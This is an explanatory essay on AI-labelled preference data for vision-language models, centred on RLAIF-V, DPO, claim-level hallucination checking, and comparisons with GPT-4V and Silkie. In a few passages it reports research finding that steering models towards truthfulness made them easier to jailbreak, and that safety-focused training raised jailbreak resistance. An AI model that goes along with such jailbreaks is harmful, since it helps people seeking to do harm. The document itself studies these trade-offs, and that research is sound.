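# Open-source and proprietary AI feedback: label quality and the trustworthiness of open and closed alignment

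## AI feedback, open models and two meanings of trustworthiness

AI feedback means training a model on preferences chosen by a model instead of a person. A developer collects two responses to the same prompt, has a model pick the better one, and then trains the model being developed so that responses like the preferred one become more likely. The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people pick the better response, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when a model does. The name RLAIF is used even when the training step involves no reinforcement learning.

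Developers of vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, at first got many of these preferences from GPT-4V, a proprietary model that outsiders could use only through OpenAI's service. *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) claimed that open models could provide the preferences instead, and that a model trained this way became more trustworthy than GPT-4V. "Open" and "trustworthy" each have more than one meaning in that claim, so both need to be defined before anyone can test it.

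### One preference pair, from prompt to update

Suppose a model in training is asked to describe a photograph of a wall clock showing about 11:20, and it writes two responses. One gives the time as around 11:20, and the other gives it as just before four, which comes from confusing the hour hand with the minute hand. The second reading is a hallucination, a statement that the image does not support.

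The developer now passes the image, the prompt and both responses to a labeler, the model that judges which of two responses is better to create training data. The labeler picks 11:20. This gives a preference pair, which consists of the input $x$ (the image and prompt), the preferred response $y_w$ ("win") and the rejected response $y_l$ ("lose"). Thousands of such pairs make up a dataset $\mathcal{D}$.

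RLAIF-V and many similar projects train on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced. Each pair has a loss, and training makes the average loss over the dataset as small as possible. For one pair the loss is

$$-\log \sigma \big( \beta \log \rho(y_w) - \beta \log \rho(y_l) \big), \qquad \text{where } \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

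Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to response $y$ for input $x$. The reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this training, so the ratio $\rho(y)$ is the factor by which this training has changed the probability of $y$. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to one between 0 and 1. The developer sets $\beta$, a positive number that controls how closely the model stays to its reference, and Yu and colleagues used 0.1.

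At the start the two models are identical, so both ratios equal 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss for the clock pair is $-\log \sigma(0)$, or about 0.693. If the 11:20 response later becomes twice as probable as it was at the start and the other response half as probable, the argument of $\sigma$ is $0.1 \times (\log 2 + \log 2) \approx 0.139$ and the loss falls to about 0.626. Each update raises the log-probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$. The update's weight is large when the model currently ranks the pair contrary to the label and small when it already agrees.

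The labeler's verdict affects this calculation only by deciding which response gets the subscript $w$. If the labeler misreads the clock, the two responses swap places and the same update pushes the model towards the wrong time. The weighting makes this slightly worse, because such a mislabelled pair counts more heavily the further training has already moved the model towards the right reading. No later step checks the label against the photograph.

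### From human labels to model labels

In the older RLHF procedure, as Rafailov and colleagues describe it, a developer first trains the model on good example answers, then has people compare pairs of its responses. The developer uses these comparisons to fit a reward model, which gives any response a score for quality. Reinforcement learning then trains the main model to produce responses with high scores, with a penalty for moving far from its starting point. The procedure usually assumes the Bradley-Terry model, in which a person prefers response $y_1$ to $y_2$ for a prompt $x$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$, where $r$ is the score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function.

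DPO uses algebra to remove the separate reward model. For the model $\pi$ that is optimal under that penalised objective, the score equals $\beta \log (\pi(y \mid x) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Subtracting the scores of two responses to the same prompt cancels this term and leaves the expression inside the loss above. Both procedures still train on judgments about which response is better.

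RLHF typically takes tens of thousands of human preference judgments. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic replaced some of these with a model's judgments. They wrote about ten principles, had a model produce two responses to each harmful prompt, and asked a model, in multiple-choice form, which response was better according to a given principle. Its answers became the preference labels for harmlessness. The paper gave RLAIF its name, but its reward model was a hybrid, because the helpfulness labels still came from people.

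In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023) directly compared training on AI labels with training on human labels. They gave PaLM 2, a large language model, a text and two candidate responses, and recorded the probabilities it assigned to answering "1" or "2", so a label could be 60–40 instead of all or nothing. They asked twice with the order reversed and averaged the results, since labelers tend to favour a position. For summaries, human raters preferred the model trained on AI labels (RLAIF) over a baseline without preference training 71% of the time, against 73% for the model trained on human labels (RLHF). For helpful dialogue the figures were 63% and 64%, and neither gap was statistically significant. On harmless dialogue, raters judged 88% of the RLAIF model's responses harmless, compared with 76% of the RLHF model's and 64% of the baseline's.

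When Lee and colleagues switched to a labeler no larger than the model in training, raters still preferred the resulting model's summaries to the baseline's 68% of the time. A labeler may therefore not have to be much stronger than the model it helps to train, which is relevant to open models. However, the experiments used only text and one company's family of models.

They also tried training without stored labels. During reinforcement learning, the language model rated each new response from 1 to 10, and the reward was the average of the ratings, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. A model used this way is called a judge, as is a model that scores or compares responses in an evaluation. The same model can be a labeler in one project and a judge in another.

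*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, explains that developers using AI feedback replace the probability that a human prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with the probability that an AI does. The results then depend on how closely the AI's preferences match human judgment and how their bias affects the model trained on them. Many systems keep some human supervision for this reason.

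Li, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Silkie*, considered human annotation infeasible at the scale they wanted, so they used GPT-4V, a proxy that can process images, to rate the responses in their dataset, VLFeedback. They were encouraged that GPT-4V's own responses averaged 4.70 out of 5, compared with 3.98 for the best open model. But GPT-4V had produced those ratings, and Li and colleagues acknowledged that this might have favoured it. Their small check against human judgement is better evidence. Three annotators reviewed 100 comparisons and agreed with GPT-4V 83.1% of the time on average.

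Yu and colleagues objected that this approach is distillation (training one model on the outputs or judgments of another, usually stronger one) and that it leaves everyone else not knowing how to produce good feedback. They found that simply replacing GPT-4V with a weaker open model gave poor labels, so they had the labeler check each response one claim at a time.

### What "open" may describe

Openness can apply to the labeler, to the published data and recipe, or to the released weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. A model can be open in one of these respects and closed in another. Li and colleagues trained Qwen-VL-Chat, an open model, with DPO on GPT-4V's ratings, and described the procedure in detail, including the wording of the rating instructions. Anyone who downloads a model built this way can inspect every parameter, but not the model that supplied the ratings.

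An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, even if its developer keeps everything else secret. A fully open model also comes with its training data and code. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has written a definition of open-source AI that is close to fully open. Under this definition, people must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. To make this possible, the developer must publish the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

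The data themselves are a partial exception. *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, from the Open Source Initiative, requires developers to share all the training data they legally can, so a system can qualify while some of its raw data stay private. Few well-known models meet even this standard. Slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025) place Llama, Mixtral and Granite outside the definition, and give OLMo and Pythia as examples of open-source AI.

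The definition requires developers to disclose their labeling procedures but does not require the labeler itself to be open. A model trained on GPT-4V's preferences could therefore qualify if its developer published the other required information.

Some projects that try hard to exclude proprietary models still use them. In *Molmo2*, Clark, Zhang and colleagues (2026) complain that the strongest open-weight video models either learn from proprietary models' synthetic data or come without their training data or recipe, much as *Molmo and PixMo* (2024) had said of image models. Clark and colleagues committed to releasing weights, data and code, and they state that they built all their data without distilling from proprietary models. Yet for one set of 140,000 questions about videos, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a proprietary model from Anthropic, drafted the initial answers from a written caption, without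 access to the video, and human annotators then accepted or revised them. This is consistent with the narrower claim that they used no closed vision-language model to look at the material, but the broader claim of no distillation is harder to defend. Also, only one of the three Molmo2 variants is built on OLMo, a fully open language model, while the other two are built on Qwen3.

The smaller version of RLAIF-V has a similar origin. It starts from LLaVA 1.5, and according to Li and colleagues, the LLaVA models learned from data that GPT-4 synthesized. Yu and colleagues also used GPT-4 as the judge in a benchmark they created. Their claim to openness is about which model labels the preference pairs, and that claim holds.

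### What "trustworthy" may mean

Yu and colleagues use "trustworthiness" to mean the absence of hallucinations. The five benchmarks they use to measure it test whether a model's statements about an image are true, and in their own benchmark the judge gauges trustworthiness "by the number of hallucinations in the response". This is a sensible requirement for a model that describes pictures, but it is narrow, because a model would lose no marks for helping a stalker work out from a photograph where somebody lives, as long as its answer was accurate.

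People who debate whether governments should restrict open models mean something different by trustworthiness. They worry about misuse, where someone asks for help in doing harm; manipulation, where someone disguises a request or plants instructions to get round a model's training; and autonomy, where a model acts through software tools without a person approving each step. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, disputes the view that open models are riskier than equally powerful closed ones. Its post is advocacy, but its topics are fairly representative of the debate. It discusses cybersecurity and the use of Chinese models in infrastructure, but not hallucination.

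There is some evidence that a model can become more trustworthy in one sense and less so in the other. Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, measured toxicity, stereotypical bias, machine ethics, truthfulness and privacy in language models aligned with general-purpose human preferences. Preference training did not reliably improve results on these measures and often made them worse. Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025), in *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, examined the tension more directly by steering a language model's internal activity towards truthful answers. The model became more accurate on factual questions but also easier to jailbreak, meaning that attackers more often got it to comply with harmful requests. Gentle steering did little harm, but at the strongest settings most attacks succeeded. They traced the effect to components of the model that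 carry information about both hallucination and refusal.

Their experiments used no images, and the steering techniques are a different kind of intervention from DPO on preference pairs. RLAIF-V may well have left its models' refusals intact, but we can't tell from a hallucination score.

Adding a safety criterion to the labeler's instructions is not enough to close the gap. GPT-4V rated the responses in Silkie's dataset for offensive or biased content as well as for accuracy, and eleven of the twelve models averaged above 4.5 out of 5 on safety. Li, Xie and colleagues attribute this to the prompts, few of which tried to provoke harmful responses. A model can learn little about safety from such labels. Bai and colleagues, by contrast, used prompts designed to draw out harmful responses and asked the labeler to judge harm. AI feedback can serve either sense of trustworthiness, depending on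 the prompts and on what the labeler is asked to judge.

### Two questions

One question is whether open models can label preferences as well as proprietary ones. The evidence includes human agreement, which is the share of a labeler's decisions that human raters accept, and the quality of the models that developers train on the labels. The other question is whether models aligned and released in the open are more or less trustworthy than closed ones, in the sense used in the policy debate, and what each approach allows in safety practice. Answering this requires safety tests and an examination of what people can do with a model after its release.

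A company could label all its data with an open model and release no weights, while an open developer could buy every label from a proprietary service and publish everything the terms allow. The clock pair would look the same in both cases. Labels also can't control what happens after release. Anyone who holds the weights can train the model further, and Mahmoud and colleagues point to several studies in which even harmless training data weakened a model's refusals. Conversely, if open-weight models did badly on every safety test, that would be little evidence of whether one of them can tell 11:20 from just before four.

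## How RLAIF-V gets usable labels from an open model

Yu and colleagues had an open model, LLaVA-NeXT 34B, give each response an overall score, then built preference pairs from the scores. Human evaluators accepted only 66.7% of the pairs. RLAIF-V makes the labeler's task easier in two ways. Both responses in a pair come from the same model under the same settings, so they differ mainly in content. The labeler also answers short yes/no questions about single statements rather than grading a whole paragraph. With these changes, evaluators accepted 96.7% of the pairs.

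### Sampling the responses

The developer samples several responses from the model in training, changing only the random seed and keeping the image, the prompt and the decoding settings (the rules for drawing each next word, such as how much randomness to allow) fixed. Yu and colleagues call this "deconfounded" generation. A confounder is something that varies along with the thing under study, which makes their effects hard to separate. If a strong model wrote the preferred response and a weak model wrote the rejected one, the two would differ in vocabulary, length and layout as well as accuracy. The DPO loss can't separate these differences, so training would push the model towards all of them. Two samples from one model share most of their style, so the main difference between them is factual.

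To test this, Yu and colleagues used prompts from RLHF-V, an earlier dataset in which people had corrected hallucinations in models' responses. They trained LLaVA 1.5 7B on pairs of sampled responses labeled by LLaVA-NeXT. On Object HalBench, which checks detailed image descriptions for objects that are not in the picture, 10.1% of the trained model's responses contained a hallucination. When they replaced the preferred responses with the human-written corrections, the figure rose to 25.7%, even though they considered the corrections more accurate. Training on the original human-feedback data gave 28.5%.

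Yu and colleagues suspect that the human text introduced superficial patterns for the model to learn. The human-corrected responses no longer matched the rejected ones in style, but they were also not text that LLaVA 1.5 7B would have produced. None of the responses in RLHF-V came from that model, and about two thirds came from Muffin and LLaVA 1.0, whose hallucination scores across eight types of question had almost no correlation with LLaVA 1.5's. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO*, argue that on-policy data (responses sampled from the model in training) are the key to this kind of training. RLAIF-V's sampling provides both on-policy data and matched style, so the experiment doesn't show which matters more.

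Another result suggests that the pairs don't have to be on-policy, meaning written by the model being trained, to be useful. Yu and colleagues had OmniLMM 12B, another open model, generate and label a set of pairs, then trained four other models on them, including LLaVA 1.5 7B. Hallucination fell in all four. This may be because the models had similar weaknesses, since OmniLMM's scores on the eight question types correlate closely with LLaVA 1.5's (0.81).

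### From a response to a score

A language model splits each response into atomic claims, which are statements small enough to check separately. It is instructed to extract facts and leave out subjective statements. It then turns each claim into a yes/no question, so that "The clock reads around 11:20" becomes "Does the clock read around 11:20?" Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model, for both tasks, using 2,000 examples of each from the larger Llama 3 70B. This is also distillation, but from one open-weight model to another. They note that a similar project, FGAIF, used ChatGPT to split the responses.

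The labeler receives the image and one question at a time. The developer doesn't need a written answer, only the probability $p_{\text{yes}}$ that the labeler would answer "yes" and the probability $p_{\text{no}}$ that it would answer "no". The labeler rejects a claim if "no" is more probable. For a response $y$ with claims $c_1, \dots, c_m$, the score is minus the number of rejected claims:

$$S(y) = -n_{\text{rej}}(y) = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big[\,p_{\text{no}}(c_i) > p_{\text{yes}}(c_i)\,\big].$$

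The symbol $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Each rejected claim subtracts one point, so a response with none scores 0.

The labeler scores each response separately, so a tendency to favour whichever response comes first can't affect the label. From all the responses to a prompt, the developer forms every pair with unequal scores and marks the higher-scoring response as preferred. To save training time, Yu and colleagues then randomly sampled at most two pairs per prompt and found little loss in performance.

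### A worked example

Suppose a photograph shows a kitchen with a clock above a wooden table. The clock shows about 11:20, two mugs and a red kettle are on the table, and nobody is in the room. The model being trained writes two descriptions of the photograph. The probabilities below are invented for illustration.

| Response | Claim | $p_{\text{yes}}$ | $p_{\text{no}}$ | Rejected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
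| A | A clock hangs above a table. | 0.94 | 0.04 | no |
| A | The table is wooden. | 0.91 | 0.06 | no |
| A | The clock reads around 11:20. | 0.55 | 0.38 | no |
| A | There are two mugs on the table. | 0.72 | 0.22 | no |
| A | The kettle is green. | 0.15 | 0.80 | yes |
| B | A clock hangs above a table. | 0.94 | 0.04 | no |
| B | The clock reads just before four. | 0.41 | 0.52 | yes |
| B | There are three mugs on the table. | 0.30 | 0.63 | yes |
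| B | A man stands at the window. | 0.07 | 0.90 | yes |
| B | The man wears a hat. | 0.10 | 0.86 | yes |

Response A scores −1 and response B scores −4, so A becomes $y_w$ and B becomes $y_l$. Training then raises the probability of the whole of A, including the green kettle, relative to B. The label means only that A has fewer detected errors than B.

The scoring is fairly robust to a single mistake. If the labeler misread the clock, rejecting 11:20 and accepting "just before four", the scores would be −2 and −3 and A would still win. The same mistake would reverse an overall verdict that depended mainly on the clock.

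But the score discards a lot of information. A narrow rejection (0.52 against 0.41) lowers the score as much as a confident one, and an error about the kettle's colour lowers it as much as an invented person. The score also depends on how the language model splits the text. B loses two points for the imaginary man because his hat is a separate claim, and it would have lost only one if the splitter had written "A man in a hat stands at the window". Finally, DPO receives only the order of the two responses, so a difference of three errors has the same weight as a difference of one.

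### Four rounds of training

A fixed set of pairs goes out of date as training proceeds, because the model's responses change while the pairs still show its old mistakes. Yu and colleagues therefore train in four rounds. In each round they take 4,000 prompts, sample new responses from the latest version of the model, have the labeler check the claims, and run DPO on the new pairs for four passes. The labeler stays the same throughout.

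Generating and labelling the data takes most of the computing time. For the 7B model, this took 48 hours on a machine with eight A100 GPUs, and training took six hours.

### Why counting errors favours responses with fewer claims

A third description of the kitchen might read, "A clock hangs above a wooden table." Both of its claims are true, so it scores 0 and beats response A, which gave the correct time and the number of mugs. The labeler checks only the claims a response makes, so it doesn't penalize omissions.

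The problem also arises in ordinary cases. Suppose the labeler has a 10% chance of rejecting each claim, independently of the others. A response with five claims would average 0.5 rejections and have a 59% chance of a perfect score. A response with ten claims would average one rejection and have a 35% chance of a perfect score. Some of these rejections would be the labeler's own errors, so even a completely accurate response would lose points for being detailed.

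Yu and colleagues also tried scoring responses by the share of claims the labeler rejects instead of the number. Human agreement fell from 96.7% to 83.3%, and after training, 27.1% of responses on Object HalBench contained a hallucination, compared with 13.3% when they used the count. This is probably because padding a response can lower the share. Two errors among twenty claims is a lower share than one among five, even if the extra claims are trivial. The count is the better choice on this evidence, but the benchmark, like the count, measures only errors, so it wouldn't show whether responses had lost useful content.

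To keep a model from simply learning that shorter responses are better, RLAIF-V balances response lengths before training. Yu and colleagues discard pairs in which the preferred response is too short, until the average lengths of preferred and rejected responses differ by less than one word. But the lengths are balanced only on average across the dataset. A dataset would pass if the preferred response were 20 words shorter in half of the pairs and 20 words longer in the other half. Length is also measured in words, while the score counts claims, so a response can reach the required length by repeating itself or describing the atmosphere, which the splitter is supposed to ignore as subjective.

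In *Say Less, Hallucinate Less*, Lee (2026) tested the public RLAIF-V 7B model for this problem on 500 photographs. Length balancing had evidently kept its captions long (93.4 words, against 89.7 for the original LLaVA 1.5 7B), but they named an average of 2.2 kinds of object instead of 3.2. Recall, the share of the objects actually present that the caption names, fell from 80.5% to 68.4%. The share of object mentions that were hallucinated fell by a much larger proportion, from 14.4% to 3.4%.

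Lee then tested how much of the reduction in hallucination the original model could achieve by stopping earlier. Lee raised the probability of ending the caption until the original model's recall dropped to that of the RLAIF-V model. This reproduced 61% of the improvement, and 58% on a second set of 500 photographs. The rest looks like a real gain in accuracy, because at equal recall the RLAIF-V model's hallucination rate was still 4.3 to 5.0 percentage points lower. On AMBER, a different benchmark, coverage had barely fallen and early stopping explained only 20% of the gain.

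When Lee made the RLAIF-V model continue its captions for longer, it recovered only 2% of the lost recall on the first set of photographs, and 94% of the additional object mentions repeated something already in the caption. The original model's captions of the same images named 47% of the objects that the RLAIF-V model had missed, so the underlying model had been able to name many of them.

The error count may not explain all of the lost recall. Lee also found lower recall in three other public versions of LLaVA 1.5 7B trained on different kinds of preference data, and two of them lost more recall than RLAIF-V. The study covers one base model and one captioning prompt, and Lee makes no claim about what in the training caused the loss. Still, an error count does not penalize a response for leaving objects out. Lee suggests training on pairs with similar recall, or rewarding responses for including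 verified objects.

### How much the claims contribute

The 66.7% figure at the start of this section comes from an experiment in which Yu and colleagues changed only how the labeler evaluated responses. They replaced the yes/no questions with a long prompt that listed several criteria and asked for overall scores. A response could earn up to three points for accuracy, one each for containing no invented objects, describing the objects' attributes and positions correctly, and describing the relations between them correctly. A separate three-point scale covered helpfulness.

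The models trained on the two sets of labels differed even more than the agreement figures suggest:

| Labels | Human agreement | Responses with hallucinations, Object HalBench | Accuracy, AMBER yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training (LLaVA 1.5 7B) | – | 54.5% | 73.5% |
| Overall score, LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 66.7% | 53.1% | 73.5% |
| Claims, OmniLMM 12B | 90.0% | 33.0% | 75.2% |
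| Claims, LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 96.7% | 20.6% | 80.5% |

Training on the overall scores achieved almost nothing. A 12B labeler that scored individual claims gave far better results than a 34B labeler that did not, though the larger labeler was still better when both scored claims.

The agreement percentages include ties, because evaluators counted as agreeing with a label if they thought the preferred response was at least as good as the rejected one. If a third of the pairs were ties, random labels would agree with evaluators on all of those and on half of the rest, which also comes to 66.7%. Yu and colleagues do not report how many pairs were ties, so we can't tell how close to chance the overall scores were, but the lack of any improvement after training suggests that they carried little information.

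The RLAIF-V paper also does not report how many pairs the evaluators judged. The percentages 66.7, 90.0 and 96.7 match 20, 27 and 29 out of 30, although multiples of 30 would fit equally well. With only 30 pairs, the advantage of claims over overall scores would still be clear, but the two labelers would differ by only two pairs. The results after training are better evidence that the larger labeler was more accurate.

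### A model that labels its own responses

In a second version of RLAIF-V, OmniLMM 12B writes the responses and checks the claims itself, without a stronger model. *Model Card for RLAIF-V* places OmniLMM in the MiniCPM-V series, a family of small open models. After four rounds, the share of its responses with hallucinations fell from 19.4% to 4.5% on Object HalBench. On MHumanEval, a set of 146 questions and descriptions that people check, it fell from 52.7% to 35.6%.

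A model can correct itself without new information, probably because checking a statement is easier than writing a correct description. While writing, the model continues a text that already contains its earlier guesses, and having mentioned a kitchen table may make it likely to mention a kettle, whether or not the image shows one. A question about the kettle alone directs the model back to the image. Training then brings its descriptions closer to these more careful answers.

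This only works for mistakes that the model can recognise. If it confuses the hour and minute hands both when describing a clock and when answering a question about it, it will accept the wrong time and may reject the right one. More rounds would repeat the error. The 90.0% agreement for OmniLMM doesn't show how common this is, because it comes from an experiment on LLaVA 1.5 7B, not on OmniLMM's own responses. A general bias toward its own writing matters less here, because the model wrote both responses in each pair.

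The version with a separate labeler also shows that a trained model can hallucinate less than the model that labeled its data. RLAIF-V 7B hallucinated in 10.5% of its responses on Object HalBench, compared with 12.6% for its labeler, LLaVA-NeXT 34B. But LLaVA-NeXT was still far ahead on MMStar, a test of general ability.

### Using the trained model to choose among responses

DPO training has a useful by-product. The score from its derivation, without the part that depends only on the prompt, can also serve as a reward for ranking new responses. For a response of $T$ tokens (words or pieces of words), it is

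$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. In a procedure called best-of-N, a developer can sample $N$ responses to a prompt, calculate the reward for each and keep the response with the highest reward. This requires the probabilities that both versions of the model assign to each token, which anyone with the two sets of weights can calculate. It doesn't require claims, yes/no questions or a separate labeler.

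The sum tends to favour short responses. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the logarithm averages −0.02 per token and $\beta$ is 0.1. A response of 50 tokens gets a reward of −0.1 and one of 100 tokens gets −0.2, although they are equally good per token. Yu and colleagues correct for this by dividing by the length:

$$\bar{r}(y) = \frac{\beta}{T} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

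Both responses now get −0.002. One test used the 12B model's reward to choose among 64 responses from LLaVA 1.5 7B. Without the correction, the chosen responses were on average 7.7 words shorter than ordinary samples. With it, they were 3.9 words longer.

Choosing the best of 32 responses reduced the 7B model's hallucination rate on Object HalBench from 10.5% to 6.8%. For the 12B model, choosing among 16 made no difference on that benchmark, where the rate was already 4.5%, but it lowered the rate on MHumanEval from 35.6% to 29.5%. The same reward also improved the responses of Qwen-VL-Chat, a model from a different developer. However, the user has to wait or pay for many responses and sees only one.

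Dividing by length has the same weakness as length balancing during training. It removes the reward's bias toward short responses, but a long response with little content can still have a high average. Yu and colleagues report how many words the chosen responses contain but not how many objects or facts, so the effect on coverage is unknown.

### What the claims cannot capture

Besides omissions, this method cannot label opinions or relevance. The splitter's instructions exclude opinions, so the score doesn't reflect whether a response's advice is sensible or its tone appropriate. Irrelevant statements don't lower the score if they are true, even if a response describes the wallpaper when the question was about the time.

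Reasoning is also difficult because the labeler checks each claim separately, so it can accept every statement in an argument whose conclusion doesn't follow from them. It might reject a false conclusion stated as a separate claim, but only if it can work out the right answer while answering only yes or no. Results on RefoMB, the benchmark Yu and colleagues created, show a small sign of this limit. On its test questions, GPT-4 judged RLAIF-V 7B more trustworthy than GPT-4V 44.4% of the time, up from 36.8% before training. For the 32 questions that required inferring things such as an object's function or a person's identity, the figure fell from 42.2% to 35.9%, though with so few questions this could be chance. Yu and colleagues also say that logical reasoning needs more complex feedback.

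The method does not assess harm, because the labeler checks only whether claims are true. A refusal contains no factual claims about the image, so it would score 0, the same as a complete and accurate answer to a harmful request. The two would tie and produce no training pair.

Some of these gaps are easier to accept when claim checking is one part of a larger training process. In *MiniCPM-V 4.5*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used RLAIF-V this way for an 8B open model. They rewarded the model for correct final answers on mathematics and other reasoning tasks, and added a reward model trained on human preferences. They used RLAIF-V in a separate stage to reduce hallucination. They extended the method to video but kept its main steps: sampling several responses from the same model, checking each claim separately, and running DPO on the resulting pairs.

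They also used claim checking earlier in training to filter examples of long step-by-step reasoning. Each example had to pass a check of its individual claims and a separate check that its answer was correct. Using both checks is reasonable because true statements can still lead to a wrong answer.

MiniCPM-V 4.5 did well on hallucination tests. On Object HalBench, 9.3% of its responses contained a hallucination, compared with 13.7% for Qwen2.5-VL 7B and 17.0% for the much larger Qwen2.5-VL 72B. Yu, Wang and colleagues credit the RLAIF-V stage. But the models also differ in architecture, data and earlier training, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from RLAIF-V. The figures also don't show whether MiniCPM-V 4.5 left out more of what was in the picture. OpenBMB's *MiniCPM-V 4.6* succeeded version 4.5 in 2026.

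Other researchers have reused the published preference pairs without repeating the procedure that produced them. *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) uses the RLAIF-V dataset to test a new variant of DPO on models including Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which is newer than RLAIF-V. Reusing the pairs takes less work and makes training methods easier to compare, but a newer model then learns from older models' mistakes instead of the fresh responses that Yu and colleagues considered important.

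Claims can also be checked while a model is answering, without preference training. Lee lists a 2026 method, EGVCA, that decides whether to admit a claim based on the evidence for it in the image. Lee's remedy for missing objects also works after training. It adds objects to the RLAIF-V caption that only the original model's caption mentions, choosing those the original model was most confident about. This brought recall almost back to its original level on new photographs, with fewer hallucinated objects than in the original captions, but only 44.8% of the added objects were really there. Lee's procedure does not check the additions against the image, which RLAIF-V's yes/no questions would do.

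## RLAIF-V compared with GPT-4V, as labeler and as model

Yu and colleagues train the same small model once on open feedback and once on GPT-4V's feedback, then check which version hallucinates less. They also compare their finished models with GPT-4V itself on a set of benchmarks. The claim of "super GPT-4V trustworthiness" in their paper's title rests on the benchmark results, not on the labeling experiment.

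### The VLFeedback dataset

The GPT-4V labels in the labeling experiment come from VLFeedback, the dataset used to train Silkie. *VLFeedback* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2024) describes a version with 82,385 prompts about some 67,000 images. More than half of the prompts come from two older datasets, whose makers had ChatGPT or GPT-4 produce questions and conversations about images from written descriptions of them. The rest include misleading questions, documents and logos, medical images, and 2,127 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers.

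GPT-4V and eleven open models, including LLaVA 1.5 7B and Qwen-VL-Chat, supplied the responses. At least four of these twelve models, chosen at random, responded to each prompt. GPT-4V then received the image, the prompt and four responses together, and rated each response from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, visual faithfulness (whether it matched the image) and ethical considerations such as privacy and bias. Li and colleagues averaged each response's three ratings, marked the response with the higher average in each pair as preferred, and dropped ties. The dataset contains about 399,000 preference pairs.

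When ratings are averaged, the preferred response isn't always the more accurate one. Suppose GPT-4V rates one description of a kitchen 5 for helpfulness, 3 for faithfulness and 5 for ethics, and another 3, 4 and 5. The averages are 4.33 and 4.00, so training favours the description that matches the image less well. That may be reasonable for a general-purpose assistant, but it hurts performance on a hallucination benchmark.

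On 200 pairs, GPT-4V agreed with human annotators 76% of the time, the same rate at which the annotators agreed with each other. On 200 pairs from the harmful prompts, GPT-4V agreed with the annotators 71% of the time, and they agreed with each other 69% of the time. Some of GPT-4V's mistakes were basic. When one prompt asked whether there was an analog clock with a white frame on the wall, all the annotators preferred the response that located the clock on the right of the image. GPT-4V gave that response the lowest mark for faithfulness and preferred one that said there was no clock. It also gave both responses full marks for helpfulness, although they contradict each other.

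### What Silkie gained

Li and colleagues trained Qwen-VL-Chat on VLFeedback with DPO, and the resulting model, Silkie, improved on everything they measured:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Qwen-VL-Chat | Silkie |
|---|---|---|---|
| MME, perception | recognising objects, scenes and text | 1439.1 | 1539.6 |
| MME, cognition | common sense, arithmetic, code | 362.5 | 397.1 |
| MM-Vet | several skills combined | 45.7 | 49.9 |
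| MathVista | mathematics with images | 40.0 | 42.5 |
| MMMU | questions that need subject knowledge | 35.9 | 37.4 |
| MMHal-Bench | faithfulness to the image | 2.89 | 3.02 |

In their earlier paper on Silkie, Li and colleagues found that the model improved mainly in fine-grained perception and complex reasoning, with clear gains in reading text and reasoning about code. It improved less in basic skills such as recognising colours and positions. But it hallucinated less than its base model, Qwen-VL-Chat. When Yu and colleagues tested both on Object HalBench, 27.1% of Silkie's responses contained a hallucination, compared with 40.4% of Qwen-VL-Chat's.

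Training on the whole dataset made no significant difference to safety, because few of the pairs concerned it. Li and colleagues therefore trained a separate model on the harmful prompts alone. Its average safety score rose from 5.71 to 7.19, and its score for resisting jailbreaks rose from 2.14 to 5.31, without loss in perception.

They also tested whether the ratings mattered by ignoring them and always marking GPT-4V's own response as preferred. The perception score fell to 1210.0, well below the untrained model's. The model had started writing detailed answers where the benchmark required a fixed format. It had learned GPT-4V's style, the kind of side effect that RLAIF-V's matched responses are meant to prevent.

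### Equal amounts of feedback

Yu and colleagues trained LLaVA 1.5 7B on equal amounts of GPT-4V's feedback and their own. Before preference training, 54.5% of the model's responses on Object HalBench contained a hallucination.

| Feedback | Human agreement | Responses with hallucinations, Object HalBench |
|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback, labeled by GPT-4V | 92.3% | 37.9% |
| RLAIF-V, labeled by OmniLMM 12B | 90.0% | 33.0% |
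| RLAIF-V, labeled by LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 96.7% | 20.6% |

The 92.3% is much higher than the 76% that Li and colleagues found because Yu and colleagues count a tie as agreement. The difference between 92.3% and 96.7% could be only one or two pairs, since the number of pairs that evaluators judged is unknown.

The difference in hallucination is much larger. LLaVA 1.5 7B hallucinated less when trained on RLAIF-V's pairs than when trained on the same amount of VLFeedback.

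But the OmniLMM row casts doubt on better labels as the explanation. Evaluators accepted slightly fewer of OmniLMM's labels than of GPT-4V's, yet the model trained on OmniLMM's labels hallucinated less, so something other than label accuracy must have helped.

### Why the experiment does not isolate the labeler

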